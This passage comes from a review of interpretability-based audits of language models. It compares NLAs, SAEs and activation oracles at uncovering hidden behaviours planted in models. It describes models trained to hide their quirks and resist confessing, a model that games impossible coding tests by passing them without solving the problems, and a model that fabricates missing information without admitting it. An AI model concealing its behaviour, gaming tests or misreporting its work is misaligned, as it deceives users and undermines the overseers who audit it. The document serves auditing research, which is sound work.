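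The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose because it didn't know about the original experiment. It could talk to the model and, depending on the run, search the training data, use an SAE or use an NLA. It had to find the root cause of the model's misbehaviour and list as many of the resulting quirks as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. A report succeeded if it established that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so listing individual quirks, such as those involving chocolate and doctors, was not enough.

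Agents with an NLA could find the root cause even without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and then found descriptions of the model's activations that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. SAEs did not reliably raise the success rate in any setup. They revealed features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

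The SAE appears to have failed because its dictionary had no feature for reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general data that did not include the invented documents, so the SAE had little opportunity to learn one. In earlier work on the same kind of model, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data. The failure here therefore reflects the SAE's training data as well as the type of tool.

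The NLA's training texts did not include the documents either, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on them. Li and colleagues found that verbalisers sometimes output facts from their own weights, so the NLA could have detected chocolate in the activation and added the explanation itself. This may not matter to a company auditing its own model, because the knowledge came from that model, but the possibility weakens the evidence that the activation contained the explanation and the SAE missed it. An NLA that started from the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a useful control.

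When agents could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well on its own and the NLA added nothing. When they could search data from all stages, they tended to look for the cause in the later stages, and the NLA was useful. It did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found, so it mainly helped them connect known quirks to a common cause. Only the NLA for the earlier layer revealed that cause.

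The NLA's developers also ran the audit and set the grading rules. An earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause that credits such evidence, then adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with two of the developers on 22 reports. The change is reasonable, since an agent without training data has little other evidence to offer. But the comparison covers one model, and it would be more convincing if outsiders repeated it on other models.

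### Audits of other models

Bazzani and Mossing came closest to a replication when they rebuilt NLAs on Qwen3-8B and designed new auditing tests. But Mossing had also worked on the original NLAs, and they did not compare NLAs with SAEs.

They also tested how much text a "state" should cover. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented the missing information without admitting it. They then averaged the activations over several neighbouring tokens and had the NLA describe the average. The descriptions revealed the fabrication more often as the window grew, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. For models hiding a secret word, a wider window made the results worse, because the word appeared mainly in descriptions of the first token of the model's turn. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for therefore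 can't choose the best window in advance.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) covered far more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. They tested SAEs and activation oracles, but not NLAs.

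The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs by conversation alone. The three best tools reached 52–58%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of texts for the audited model to continue, and didn't read activations. Among the tools that work with activations, activation oracles and one form of steering did best, each improving on conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours, while SAEs helped little overall. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On models that had learned it from documents, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with the best prompting tools.

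As in the Haiku audit, a verbaliser ranked above an SAE, but whether tools that use activations helped at all depended on the audited model. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received only the milder training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The Haiku model had also learned about its biases from documents, so it may have been an unusually favourable case for reading activations.

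Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a relevant clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. An auditor given a list of features still has to think of the hypothesis that connects them.

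In all of these audits except the test of invented information, researchers had put the behaviour into the model. Karvonen and colleagues instead studied odd behaviour that nobody had intended. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the function's parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it made the error in only 1 of 30. An agent read the original transcript and estimated how likely a proposed edit, such as this renaming, was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

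Karvonen and colleagues found that none of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone, for either of the two models they studied. The result was the same with agents from three different companies, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for the tools. Three of the four researchers had helped develop NLAs, so unfamiliarity with that tool probably doesn't explain the result.

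The agents used the tools, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In some cases the output revealed a memorised association and led to a better prediction, but in others it misled the agent or left out what mattered. The task is to identify the cause of a behaviour, which the tools' output almost never includes, and the transcript already contains most of the other clues. In the Haiku audit, the agent needed to find an idea that the model was concealing, so a description that mentioned the idea was enough. Implanted behaviours may also be easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas behaviours that develop during ordinary training may be more spread out.
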